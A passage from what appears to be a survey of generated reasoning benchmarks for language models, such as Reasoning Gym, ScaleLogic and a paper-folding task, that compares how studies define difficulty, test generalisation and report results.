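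MAGMA does not measure length generalisation, because its training and test graphs are the same sizes. It avoids the repeated problems that can occur in CLRS-Text by including each problem only once. For graphs of five nodes, it uses 800 problems for training, 112 for validation and 112 for testing. The total, 1,024, is the number of possible undirected graphs with five labelled nodes.

### Letting a program apply each step

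A model that does well when someone corrects its earlier steps may still fail on its own. Podstawski (2026) measured performance in both conditions in *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*. At each step, the model reads the graph and the algorithm's current state and writes one action, such as the next link to add to a tree. An ordinary program applies the action and returns the new state, so the model never has to update the state itself.

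Podstawski trained separate versions of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, for each of six algorithms and tested them on 150 new graphs. These are the results for Llama. The last column is calculated as if the model made errors independently, at its average rate, over a run of average length (about 24 or 25 steps).

| Algorithm | Correct steps, given the correct state | Completely correct runs | Expected if errors were independent |
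|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Depth-first search | 99.8% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Graph colouring | 98.8% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Prim | 93.9% | 41.3% | 21.4% |
| Borůvka | 92.7% | 21.3% | 15.6% |
| Dijkstra | 83.5% | 13.3% | 1.0% |

The build-up of small errors is enough to explain the large gap between the first two columns, so Podstawski rightly warns that the gap alone does not prove that a model gets worse after its own mistakes. Llama completed about as many runs as the independence formula predicts, or more, probably because its errors were concentrated in the harder graphs. Qwen exceeded the prediction most clearly. It got 97.0% of steps right in breadth-first search, which would give 46% correct runs if errors were independent, but 95.3% of its runs were correct.

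The training and test graphs all had 20 to 30 nodes, so this experiment does not test extrapolation either. But the method would suit such a test. If a model chose the right actions on larger graphs when the program tracked the state, but failed when it had to write the state itself, the choice of actions would not be the problem.

Podstawski's study and MAGMA, by Taylor and colleagues, have four algorithms in common, but their scores are not comparable. MAGMA's "trajectory accuracy" averages over steps, so a model that gets nine steps out of ten right scores 90%. The same model will usually get zero on Podstawski's score for complete runs.

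### Reasoning Gym

Reasoning Gym, the library of over 100 generators by Stojanovski and colleagues, covers far more kinds of problem than CLRS-Text, including algebra, logic and games. Users can change a problem's difficulty, its structure (such as the depth of a proof) or only its appearance (such as the names of variables).

Because the library can check answers automatically, researchers can use it for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, which does not require worked solutions, a model attempts the same problem several times, the library scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

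The researchers tested models at an easy and a hard setting of each task. From the easy setting to the hard one, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 71.9 points on code, 33.8 on graphs and 25.6 on algorithms. The researchers call this a difficulty cliff and take it as a sign that the models' abilities are shallow. But the size of the fall depends on how far apart they set easy and hard, and two settings are too few to tell whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually. The models are also from 2025 and now out of date.

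### The same tasks at different levels

A shared library does not ensure that two studies test the same problems. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, used five Reasoning Gym tasks but defined their own levels of difficulty for each. They wanted to find the most useful training problems for a model as it improves. The form of reinforcement learning they used learns nothing from a problem if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so they gave each problem a score called regret:

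regret = 1 − (successful attempts / all attempts), or 0 if no attempt succeeds

A problem that a model solves in two attempts out of eight has a regret of 0.75. Their method favours levels with high regret and creates new levels by making small random changes to them, such as adding a die. They compared it with other ways of choosing levels, using four seeds and models with about 4 billion parameters for most tasks.

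| Task | Levels in the test | Best rival method | Frontier learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target by arithmetic) | 3 to 6 numbers | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto goals) | 1 to 6 boxes | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Dice (calculate a probability) | 2 to 5 dice with 8 to 20 faces | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 4 to 18 terms | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Largest island (find the biggest connected area) | grids from 8 × 10 to 15 × 18 | 52.0% | 73.7% |

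These averages depend heavily on which levels are tested. Frontier learning scored 20.7% on the four levels of the dice task that use five dice. Without those levels, its average on the task would be about 89% instead of 71.8%. Another group could use the same generator, stop at four dice and report a much higher score for a worse method.

The ranking of the rival methods also changed between tasks. Drawing fresh problems at random from all levels was the best rival on Countdown and decimal arithmetic but the worst on dice. These tasks all came from one library, so studies that share a library can still rank methods differently if they choose different tasks from it.

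Faro and colleagues kept the exact test levels out of training, but the model could train on levels around them. The test therefore measures whether the model can handle new combinations of settings, and gives little evidence about problems beyond the training range. They print the settings of every test level, so others can repeat the test. A full report would also include the library version, because repairing faulty checkers like the one Sileo and colleagues found can change the scores.

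### Does training on generated problems help elsewhere?

If training on generated problems improves scores on unrelated tests, the model has probably learned something beyond the generator's patterns. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

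Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, did a similar experiment with logic problems from their own generator, ScaleLogic. Each problem lists facts and rules, such as "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and asks which of four statements follows from them. The generator works backwards:

1. It picks four statements and builds a separate proof for each, down to a chosen depth.
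2. It leaves one proof intact and breaks the other three by removing or reversing a single fact or rule.
3. It adds some distracting rules and writes everything as sentences with invented words.

All four statements have proofs of the same depth, so the model cannot find the answer by looking for the longest chain. Researchers can change the depth and the logic independently. The simplest version has only "if–then" rules, and the richest adds "and", "or", "not" and rules that apply to everyone.

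| Training problems | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, mathematics | Qwen2.5 3B | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Reasoning Gym, mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| Reasoning Gym, mathematics | Qwen2.5 3B | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Reasoning Gym, mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B | MATH | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| ScaleLogic, "if–then" rules only | Qwen3 4B | Average of eight mathematics and science tests | 49.4% | about 52% |
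| ScaleLogic, richest logic | Qwen3 4B | Average of eight mathematics and science tests | 49.4% | 60.1% |

For Reasoning Gym, only Qwen's gain on MATH clearly exceeds the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, which is about 1 to 1.6 points for each difference. The same training therefore helped Qwen a lot but hardly helped the other model. Training on algorithmic tasks also raised Qwen's score on Reasoning Gym's geometry tasks from 0.8% to 23.2%. But the training also rewarded correct formatting, and a model that starts near zero may improve a lot just by learning how to present its answers.

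The evidence from ScaleLogic is stronger. Training with rewards unrelated to correctness did not produce the same gains, so more practice at writing answers is not enough to explain them. Richer logic also helped more for the same amount of training. After about 100 steps, the gain was 2.3 points with "if–then" rules and 6.3 points with the richest logic.

ScaleLogic also shows that doing better on other tests is different from generalising to larger problems. Wang and colleagues' training added more than 10 points on other tests. They also tested their models on deeper proofs than those in training, using the richest logic. Models trained on deeper proofs could solve deeper ones, but even the best were close to guessing at about three times their training depth.

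The cost of raising this limit depends on the logic. The researchers measured how many training steps T a model needed to reach 90% accuracy on proofs of up to depth D:

T ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 for "if–then" rules, so doubling the depth takes about twice as much training. For the richest logic it was 2.60, so doubling the depth takes about six times as much. Starting with shallow proofs and gradually adding deeper ones lowered the exponent for the richest logic to 2.30. Problems of depth 12 therefore differ greatly in difficulty between the two cases, even though they come from the same generator.

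### When a bespoke task is the better choice

Wang and colleagues wrote their own generator because existing collections gave them only coarse control over the number of reasoning steps and no separate control over the logic. They needed to control the two precisely and separately to measure how the exponent changes. Custom tasks are often the best way to study how one factor affects a model.

The softmax study shows the same advantage. Veličković and colleagues had only one attention head to examine in the priority task, so they could test a remedy without retraining. Gemma has many heads in many layers, and the researchers thought that finding out which ones matter for CLRS-Text would be a separate research project.

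Gokul and Meher combined their CLRS-Text pilot with two custom tasks that let them vary the number of steps separately from the size of the problem. In one, called Folding, a program folds a square sheet several times and punches a hole in it, and the model has to identify which original cells have holes. They trained the model on one to four folds of sheets with sides of 4 or 6 cells, then tested it on five to eight folds, on sheets with sides of 8 cells, or on both.

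| Version | Training range | More folds | Larger sheet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute encoding | 97.0% | 2.1% | 17.1% | 0.4% |
| Rotary encoding | 97.8% | 65.1% | 19.1% | 1.8% |
| Absolute with ORION | 97.8% | 2.6% | 17.1% | 0.4% |
| Rotary with ORION | 98.5% | 66.7% | 19.6% | 2.2% |

Rotary encoding made a large difference on longer sequences of folds and almost none on larger sheets. If a test had increased both together, as larger CLRS-Text problems usually do, all four models would have failed, hiding the difference between them.

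In the abstract, Gokul and Meher credit rotary encoding with length extrapolation, at 59.8%, and ORION with depth extrapolation, at 66.7%. But in the results table, both figures are depth scores for the two methods together, 59.8% on their other bespoke task and 66.7% on Folding. Rotary encoding alone provides nearly all of the improvement, and ORION adds 1.6 points on Folding.

Bespoke tasks can also have faults that nobody else has had a chance to find. On Folding, accuracy fell sharply when the sheet had sides of 8, even with very few folds. Gokul and Meher point out that the sheet's size is given to the model as a token, and that the token for 8 never appeared in training. The failure may therefore come from one unfamiliar token, in which case it would be weak evidence about whether the model can handle larger sheets. Training on a few one-fold problems with sides of 8 would make the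 token familiar and show whether it caused the failure.
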